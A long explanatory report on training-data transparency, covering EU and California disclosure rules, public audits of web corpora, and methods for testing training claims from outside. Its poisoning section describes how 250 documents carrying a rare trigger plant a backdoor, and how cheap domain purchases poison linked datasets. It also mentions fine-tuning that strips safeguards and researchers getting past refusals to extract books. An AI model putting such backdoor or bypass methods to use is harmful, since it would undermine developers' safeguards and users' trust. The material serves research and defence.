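The summary for Apertus closely follows the template. The Swiss AI Initiative answered every question and marked the ones that did not apply, so readers can tell an inapplicable question from one the developer declined to answer. Blankvoort and his co-authors took off a few points for irrelevant detail but recommend the summary as an example for other developers. Specific answers can also be brief. For example, Bielik's summary lists Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian among its data, which speakers of those languages could look up.

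The weakest document was Microsoft's "data summary" for Phi-4. Microsoft did not answer the question about whether it had trained the model on public data, writing instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the questions about user data entirely. However, Microsoft had not labeled the document as the summary required by the AI Act, and it had released Phi-4 early enough that no summary was due until 2027.

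The larger developers' summaries are better than this but have some of the same problems. The AI Accountability Lab quotes Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which does not rule out later data. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which does not confirm that it did. Most developers that name Common Crawl do not say which snapshots they used. Mistral and some others did not name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Google covered whole families of models with one document, even where the models differed significantly.

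The same companies had already published some of the information in these summaries voluntarily. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the European rule took effect, and its system card described the training data in one sentence. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces that sentence, which lists the sources as the public internet, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers. The summary for GPT-6 Astra adds a size range and the name of a public dataset. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro already listed most of the template's categories, including user data and synthetic data, but gave no names or amounts.

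A standard form still has some value. Readers can see which questions a developer skipped, and regulators have a definite requirement to enforce.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were not easy to answer.

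The requests covered copyright and safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

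If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to respond. The penalty for breaking the rules on summaries is up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a fine or an order to correct a summary, and the AI Accountability Lab described the AI Office as still investigating. In August, the lab could find only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also graded summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, none of which earned better than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The copyright requests may have prompted some of these summaries, since they went partly to companies that had not published one, but the recipients' names are not public. So far, pressure on developers has done more to get summaries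 published than to make them informative, which would require the AI Office to reject summaries already filed.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians, including free ones, if the developer has released or substantially updated them since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics developers must cover. They must describe the sources or owners of their datasets, the number and kinds of data points, and how the data serves the system's purpose. They must state whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed the data. They must also explain any cleaning, give the dates of collection and first use, and disclose whether they used synthetic data.

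Some of these questions are more direct than Europe's. The European form, for example, has no single question about whether the training data includes copyrighted works. But California requires only a "high-level summary", with no official form and no list of websites, so each developer decides how much detail to give. The law sets no penalty of its own, and a state legislative committee expected it to be enforced through California's general unfair competition law.

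OpenAI responded with one document that groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also says the company began collecting data around 2018. Apart from the synthetic data and the date, the document closely matches the sentence in the GPT-5 system card. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that copyright holders cannot tell from the document whether OpenAI used their work. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, also lists Anthropic among the companies working to comply.

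Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, posted a similarly broad disclosure and sued California's attorney general over the law. In a complaint filed on December 29, 2025, it argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

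On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He considered the disclosures probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional (Loring, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

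California's defense of AB 2013 may limit what the law can achieve. The state argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. A requirement for more general descriptions is easier to defend against a trade-secret claim, but an illustrator can learn less from them about whether Grok was trained on her drawings. If the courts accept this defense, California may find it harder to argue later that a disclosure like OpenAI's is too vague.

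### Why the summaries are short, and the replies

Developers first explained that they needed time. In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were working to understand the European requirements. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons adds that preparing a summary takes money and staff. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) counters that if small teams can prepare one, well-funded companies can too. The small teams often had simpler data to describe, but a company that crawls the web for training data already has to keep track of which sites it has crawled.

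Trade secrets are a more serious concern. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Open Future doubts this because it expects that every large developer has trained on nearly all the public text it could get, which would make their lists of top domains almost identical. Nobody can test that prediction until at least two large developers publish their lists. If it is right, the lists would reveal little to competitors. Developers differ more in how they filter and combine the data, which the European form does not require them to disclose. Open Future's argument is weaker for private datasets that a company has paid for, but the form already lets developers describe those only vaguely.

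The risk of copyright lawsuits also gives developers a reason to keep their summaries brief. But that risk is a poor justification for brevity under European law, because one stated purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

Rightsholders think the Commission conceded too much before any developer had filled in the template. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*, the European Federation of Journalists joined other media and creative groups in criticizing the final version, after repeated calls for more detail. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* notes that the Commission adopted Open Future's categories of data but replaced its proposed precise figures with broad ranges. World Commerce Review's *The EU is still caught in an AI copyright bind* defends the incomplete domain list on the grounds that the publishers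 most likely to be left off are small, and for many of them, negotiating a license would cost more than it would bring in. That argument addresses only payment, and a small publisher may also want to know whether a developer ignored its request not to be crawled.

Orr's main criticism would apply even to a complete list of sources. A list shows what a developer collected but not why, and engineers make many of the important choices earlier, when they decide which links a crawler should follow first. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favor older, well-connected English-language sites run by institutions. Anyone challenging that bias would need to know the crawler's rules, which neither law requires developers to publish.

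## What researchers learn when training data is open

Outsiders can search a published corpus for things its makers did not think to mention. They can count the websites in it, look for a name or a test question, and examine what the filters removed. They can also change one thing about the data, train a new model and measure the difference.

### What C4 turned out to contain

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. They published the filtering code but not the filtered text. Ai2 later ran the code and released the result, about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Dodge, Sap and colleagues then examined the corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

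The largest single source of text in C4 was Google's patent search site. Many of its patents came from offices that work in languages other than English, and software had translated them, so a corpus meant to hold clean human writing contained a good deal of machine-written text. US military websites also supplied more text than the researchers expected. The researchers then searched C4 for the reference answers to several tests that ask a model to write something, such as a summary, and found between about 2 and 25 percent of them, depending on the test.

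The most consequential finding concerned the pages Google had removed from the corpus because they contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only about 31 percent fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science or law. The researchers also used a classifier to estimate each writer's dialect and found that the filter removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6 percent in white American English. The filter was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including many that were neither sexual nor offensive. A technical report could have accurately described this filter as removing pages with obscene words without giving readers any reason to suspect these effects.

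Journalists could use the corpus too. In 2023 the *Washington Post* worked with Ai2 to analyze the 15 million websites in C4. It set aside about a third of them because it could not categorize them, then ranked the remaining 10 million and let readers search the list. A site known for pirated e-books ranked 190th, and two sites that republish state voter records were in the top 100.

Meta never released the full training data for Llama 1, but its report on the model listed C4 as 15 percent of the training mixture. Researchers can therefore use these findings about C4 to identify some of Llama 1's faults. They can't make the same inference from the later Llama reports.

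### Illegal and private images

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images, with their captions, that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B.

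Viewing such images is illegal in most circumstances, so Thiel designed a search that did not require it. He used LAION's safety scores to select the entries most likely to be explicit, then sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a numerical fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images. Next he searched for entries similar to the matches and ran them through a classifier built to detect abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked candidates. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many links were already dead and PhotoDNA recognizes only previously reported images.

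The suspected entries made up about one in every 1.8 million entries. A random sample of a million would more likely than not have contained none of them, so a developer could inspect a large sample in good faith, find nothing and report that the dataset was clean.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, when the findings became public. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its links with lists from child-protection organizations. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study, and published enough information for people with old copies to delete the same entries. None of this changed the models already trained on the original. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, also in August 2024, but people who had downloaded it kept their copies.

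In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined about 0.1 percent of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found thousands of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, and more than 800 résumés and cover letters that they could connect to real people. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but from the faces it missed in the sample, Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed about 102 million in all. CommonPool's makers could truthfully say that they had blurred faces, but researchers needed the images to measure how often the blurring failed.

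### Tracing an answer to its sources

Ai2's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from text a model has written, rather than from the data as audits do, and searches the training data for matching passages. It covers the whole training set of Ai2's OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model at the time, and returns results in a few seconds.

The search is fast because Ai2 built a sorted index of the corpus in advance. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 42 steps.

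The software finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Common phrases such as "one of the most important" would fill the results, so the software keeps only the stretches made of the least common words. It then shows the documents that contain them, starting with those most relevant to the answer.

When training data is open, users can check whether a surprising claim came from a reliable page or a striking phrase was borrowed, and researchers can check whether the data contained the solution to a hard problem the model solved. But finding a phrase in a document doesn't prove that the model learned it there. The same text may appear elsewhere in a different form, and a model can combine facts from pages that share no phrase with its answer. To establish a cause, researchers have to train models on different data and compare them.

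### Repeated text

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) studied duplicates in the C4 corpus and found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of the corpus: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured how much of the output copied at least 50 tokens in a row from C4.

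| Training data | Share of output copied from C4 |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.9% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% |

Removing duplicates from training data cut copying by a factor of ten or more. Copying also rises faster than the number of repetitions. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

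A developer's statement that it removed duplicates does not show how often a page appears in the final training mixture, because developers also repeat some pages deliberately, as Ai2 did with its best web pages for Olmo 3. The repetition may well be justified by the improvement in the model's skills. But if one of those pages contained a person's home address, researchers assessing the privacy risk would need to know how often the address occurs in the final mixture.

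### Poisoned documents

An attacker can plant text where a developer's crawler will collect it in order to tamper with a model. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

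Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a rare marker and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever the marker appeared. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including extra runs with more or less clean data and three repetitions of each setup.

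One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was still vulnerable. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data, which is too small a source to show up in any developer's table of percentages.

An attacker may be able to poison a dataset without writing new pages. LAION's datasets contain links rather than images, so the owner of a linked website can change what later users download. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that someone could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, an earlier dataset, or about 40,000 images. Openness would have helped the attacker, because the published links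 show which domains to buy. Publishing a fingerprint of each image alongside its link would let users detect whether an image has changed.

Open data makes planted documents possible to find, although a searcher has to guess what to look for. A developer could also add documents and leave them out of the published corpus. The usual tests of whether a model came from the stated data can miss so small an addition, as Donaghy and colleagues point out. Their own method would expose the addition if an auditor replayed the right step of training. Suppose auditors replay a random 1 percent of the steps. If the 250 documents are spread over 250 steps, the chance of catching at least one is

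1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the developer packs them into ten steps, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and auditors would have to replay about 22 percent of the steps to bring it back to 92 percent.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave text out of training data on purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether omitting text about dangerous biology keeps that knowledge out of the model. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. Most safeguards that developers add after pretraining fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning.

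The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and amount of training and differed only in the filtering. To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive topics. The strong filter deleted every document with two or more of these terms. A weaker filter passed those documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. In the table below, the mixed version uses the strong filter for pretraining and the weaker one for the final 50 billion tokens.

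| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, answer options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the biology questions, so the strong filter removed all of the model's measurable knowledge when the options were hidden and about 42 percent of its margin above guessing when they were visible. Some of the remaining margin may reflect test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of the original 1,273 questions from the multiple-choice test because three other models had picked the right answers without seeing the questions, but subtler clues may remain.

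The filtered models also remained substantially resistant to further training through 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of the text they had missed. That attack takes 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. Good text is harder to get, and the biology dataset and its accompanying tests cost their makers more than $200,000.

A filtered model could still answer questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a relevant passage, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked answers drawn from the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were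 sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with bad requests can arise from almost anything.

Like the word list Google used for C4, this one flagged many harmless documents. On a varied set of labeled documents, it caught 98 percent of the sensitive ones, but only 44 percent of those it flagged were sensitive. The strong filter deleted 8.4 percent of pretraining documents. With the classifier set to remove only documents it scored as more likely than not to be sensitive, filtering deleted 0.9 percent. A developer could describe either as filtering out dangerous biology. Several leading developers had mentioned this kind of filtering by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what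 method or how they judged its success.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's published account of the model's ability to break into software. Moonshot had not set out to teach this ability, but it rose steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

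Moonshot then ran its own test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version, trained without it, solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so removing the data reduced the gain over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth.

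Even that may overstate what Moonshot showed. Constantin also reports a score of 85.7 percent for a DeepSeek model on the same test. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). If each score is the share of tasks solved, any test with fewer than 200 tasks that produced all four must have had a multiple of 21 tasks. The test quite possibly had 21, in which case the two versions differed by two tasks. If two equally capable models failed six tasks between them at random, they would differ by at least two about two-thirds of the time. The drop from 19 tasks to 17 could therefore be luck, though the rise from 7 to 17 is much too large to be.

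To confirm that the removal caused the drop, an outsider would need several things that Moonshot has not published:

- access to the version trained with the security data, which Moonshot could give to trusted evaluators without releasing it
- a description of the removed material, and how Moonshot identified it
- evidence that the two versions otherwise had the same training, including what replaced the removed data
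- the test itself, the number of tasks and the results of repeated runs

A fine-tuning attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would also show how quickly the lost ability comes back. Anyone with enough chips can try this on the released weights. The ability may come back easily, since K3.1 Pro shares K3's pretraining and presumably kept whatever K3 learned about security from it.

Outsiders can measure a model's abilities without seeing its training data, but they have to guess at the causes. British and American government evaluators tested the earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of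 distilling Anthropic's models, and Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so training data copied from Claude would contain few examples of hacking. But the scores would also make sense if Moonshot had collected little security data, and researchers would need a list of the training sources to tell which explanation is right.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 1,200 times as much. This difference in scale weakens some findings more than others.

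The audits are unaffected. The passports in CommonPool are there whatever size of model a developer trains on it.

The results on memorization probably understate the problem. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested models of different sizes trained on the same data and found that larger ones could reproduce more of it. On a sample that included many heavily repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share reproduced by 19 percentage points.

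The poisoning trend across four model sizes is good evidence that scale alone offers little protection, but even the largest model, at 13 billion parameters, is small. The pretraining experiments also tested only a backdoor that produces gibberish. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might need more documents, and post-training might remove it. However, Islam and Zaman cite a 2026 experiment by Minder and colleagues in which changes to pretraining still affected the model after identical post-training.

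Filtering is the least certain to carry over. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was only moderately good at the biology questions, and a much more capable model might work out missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. The researchers did not test models that process images or that had gone through ordinary post-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest to a full-scale test, and its drop in hacking performance was small and may have been due to chance. But Moonshot removed data late in training, and hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether removing virology papers from the start would work on a model that large.

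### What a safety reviewer would want to know

These studies suggest a short list of facts about training that bear on safety, which differs from what most technical reports contain. For example, most reports on open-weight models give the total number of training tokens, but the list does not include it.

| Fact about training | Where it mattered | What a reviewer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
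| Named sources, with dates and amounts | C4, poisoned documents | Look up known faults and judge who could have planted text |
| Checks for illegal and private material, with the number of matches | LAION-5B, CommonPool | Distinguish a clean result from a check that nobody ran |
| Each safety filter's target, stage, share removed and error rates | C4, *Deep Ignorance* | Judge how likely the model is to lack the knowledge, and what else it lost |
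| How often the most repeated passages occur in the final mixture | Duplicates in C4 | Estimate the risk that the model recites private text |
| Overlap between training data and each safety test | C4 | Discount scores on questions the model has seen |
| Which models wrote the synthetic data | Kimi K3 | Look for habits and gaps copied from those models |
| Results with and without a safety measure, with the number of tasks and runs | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Distinguish a real effect from chance |

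A developer could disclose nearly all of this without releasing its corpus. It could calculate error rates, repetition counts and overlap privately and publish them in a few lines. Outsiders would then have to trust the figures or test what they can from the model's behavior.

### Who gets caught

Critics of disclosure can point to LAION, which published its list of links and had to withdraw its best-known dataset after a researcher found abuse material in it. Companies that had trained image generators on private collections from the same web faced no comparable finding, because outsiders could not search those collections. Other developers could reasonably conclude that keeping their data private is safer.

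LAION did benefit from the scrutiny, because specialists searched its data for free and the cleaned version is better than the original. Closed developers benefit too, since they can check their own collections for the problems that others found in C4 and LAION-5B, and they don't have to tell anyone what they find. As long as only open developers face this scrutiny, they bear the burden of producing knowledge that everybody uses.

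Requiring closed developers to undergo the same checks would remove much of that unfairness without making them publish their data. Thiel's search compared fingerprints of the images, without anyone at Stanford looking at the images themselves. A child-protection organization could run the same comparison on a company's own servers and publish only the number of matches.

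## Testing claims about training from outside

Without a company's cooperation, outsiders cannot run checks on its servers and have only the model and the developer's description of it. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, states that it pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of publicly available and licensed text written by people, and that it chose not to use synthetic data at that stage. An outsider can calculate whether a token count is consistent with a compute figure, but not whether either is true. What else an outsider can test depends on whether the developer provides only the model, records of the training run, or everything needed to repeat the run.

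### Recovering text from a model

If a model can write out most of a novel, its training data almost certainly contained that novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers measured how much of a book each model would reproduce, counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent with Grok 3 and 4 percent with GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two.

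These are some of the most successful cases. Although the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 had memorized heavily, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. A low figure also does not show that a book was missing from the training data, because a model may refuse to continue, as GPT-4.1 did after the first chapter, or may have learned from the book without memorizing it.

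A high figure can also mislead, because a capable model can copy text from its instructions whether or not it trained on that text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes models that, by copying this way, reproduced unseen passages at essentially the same rate as training passages, and it recommends always testing both. Copying cannot explain the Harry Potter results, since Ahmed and colleagues supplied only a short opening passage. But even when a model reproduces a complete novel, outsiders cannot tell from the output whether the developer bought, licensed or pirated its copy.

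### Membership inference

Models do not memorize most of their training text this thoroughly, but training on a text usually makes it slightly more predictable to the model. Membership inference is an attempt to detect that difference from the model's loss, its average error in predicting the text.

The loss alone is a poor guide. A model might have a loss of 2.30 on a poem and 1.10 on a software license simply because license wording is more predictable. Researchers can allow for this with a reference model that never trained on the text:

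score = reference model's loss − tested model's loss

If the reference model's loss on the poem is 2.35, the poem scores 0.05, which is weak evidence that the tested model trained on it. The researchers then set a threshold, often the score that only 1 percent of unseen texts exceed. This gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

A rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it can still produce mostly false accusations. In a controlled experiment, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, caught 3.8 percent of training documents at that threshold. Suppose someone uses the same test to screen 100,000 documents:

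| Documents that were in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues urged researchers to report how many training texts a method correctly identifies at very low false-positive rates, instead of its average accuracy. Most earlier methods did poorly by that standard. Their method, LiRA, did much better, but *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that its positive results are substantially less reliable when few of the tested texts were used in training and the model has not overfitted to its training data.

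### Why early results looked better

Many early successes at identifying training data came from comparing training and unseen texts that also differed in other ways. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, took its training examples from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen examples from pages about events after the start of 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a classifier that used only the words on each page, without access to a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it identified 94.7 percent of the training pages, while the best published method identified 43.2 percent. Checking only the dates mentioned on each page identified 52.3 percent.

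Das and colleagues beat the published methods in this way on all eight test sets they examined. Even a one-month gap in dates left clues in the wording. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline. A method that seems to detect training data may therefore be detecting a text's age. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) still uses one of these test sets, BookMIA, whose unseen books all date from 2023 or later, but it also uses sets designed to reduce the problem.

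*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by using models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints and the order of the training data. A model saved partway through training has been trained on the earlier batches but not the later ones. Because the developer shuffled the data, the earlier and later batches should differ only by chance. The paper tests six published methods on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

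Those methods don't train reference models, so a stronger method that does might still have succeeded. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well LiRA could do. They measured how often it ranked a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time. Under ordinary training conditions, LiRA stayed below 70 percent, and it reached only 55 percent on the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Training a small model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the figure from 62 to 74 percent.

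Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect it by membership inference. A negative result from one method is therefore little help in predicting the result of the other.

### One document or a whole collection

Banaei and colleagues removed most of the remaining doubt about comparison sets by controlling the training data themselves. Ai2 had published everything needed to repeat the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of its small OLMo 2 model. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They used Ai2's own model, trained on the same data without the additions, as the reference.

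Training the model once on a new document lowered its loss on that document by about 0.022 relative to the paired document, so it gave each token about 2 percent more probability. The added document showed the larger gain in 85 percent of pairs. But gains varied so much between documents that the test could rarely identify an added document with confidence. A refined score that accounted for this noise raised the detection rate from 3.8 to 8.8 percent.

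Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the original test detected 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. The detection rate also rose with repetition, from 6 percent for papers used once in training to 41 percent for those used four times and 79 percent for those used eight times, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. A developer that repeats its best pages, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, therefore makes those pages easier to detect. After post-training, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

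A newspaper usually wants to know whether a model trained on its archive rather than on one article, and weak signals from many documents add up. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers could detect training on a collection 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false-positive rate. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) explains the general technique, called dataset inference, which scores a suspect collection and a comparable one the model has not seen, then tests whether the suspect collection scores systematically higher.

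If the two collections are not comparable, the result can be badly wrong. Training on scientific papers also made unseen papers more predictable, and this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Testing more papers would not fix this, because the same bias affects them all.

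An outsider would also struggle to find a suitable reference model, because closed developers don't release checkpoints from before mid-training or second models trained on the same data in a different order. For OLMo 2, a second model of this kind worked almost as well as the original reference and required 14 pairs, while the public checkpoint from before mid-training required 87.

### What would count as proof

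In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that no membership test of this kind can prove a copyright holder's case against a commercial model. To show that a false accusation is unlikely, the copyright holder would need to know how the model would behave if it had not been trained on the disputed text, which would require retraining it on data that only the developer has.

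Comparing a published article with unpublished drafts does not solve the problem, because other sites may quote or discuss the article. A model trained on those pages could predict the article better than the drafts even if the article itself was not in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of long passages as proof, along with two methods that publishers must prepare in advance. A publisher can watermark its text, or add a random marker known as a canary. Suppose a newspaper puts a random nine-digit number in an article. If a model never trained on that number, it has no reason to prefer it to the other billion possibilities. The chance that the number still ranks among the model's *k* most likely is then

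false-positive rate ≤ *k* / number of possible markers

If the canary ranks in the top 1,000, the chance of a coincidence is at most one in a million. Canaries cannot help the author of a book that developers have already collected, and a canary that appears only once in the training data may have too little effect on the model to detect.

Developers may want to prove the opposite, that they left a dataset out. A test that fails to detect the dataset is not enough, because the test may be weak. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks a dataset's documents by how well a model predicts their text. Two models that have not trained on the dataset tend to produce similar rankings, and training on it changes the order. For one set of Wikipedia pages, the correlation between two small models' rankings was 0.84 when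 neither had trained on the pages and 0.25 when one had.

To turn this into a test, Shetty and colleagues make a second version of the reference model by training it on the dataset while teaching it to imitate the tested model. If the tested model's ranking agrees better with the original reference than with this second version, the tested model probably did not train on the dataset. The test works with as few as 100 documents. It could support a developer's claim to have excluded a particular archive. However, the example above involved 6 billion tokens of extra training, and less training on a dataset might change the ranking less.

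Researchers are also trying to estimate a model's whole data mixture from outside. One experiment in *LLMSurgeon* (2026) uses small GPT-2 models trained on known mixtures, including one with 70 percent books. Even an accurate estimate of these proportions would not identify any particular book.

Except for extraction, these tests generally need the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, but only some commercial services provide them.

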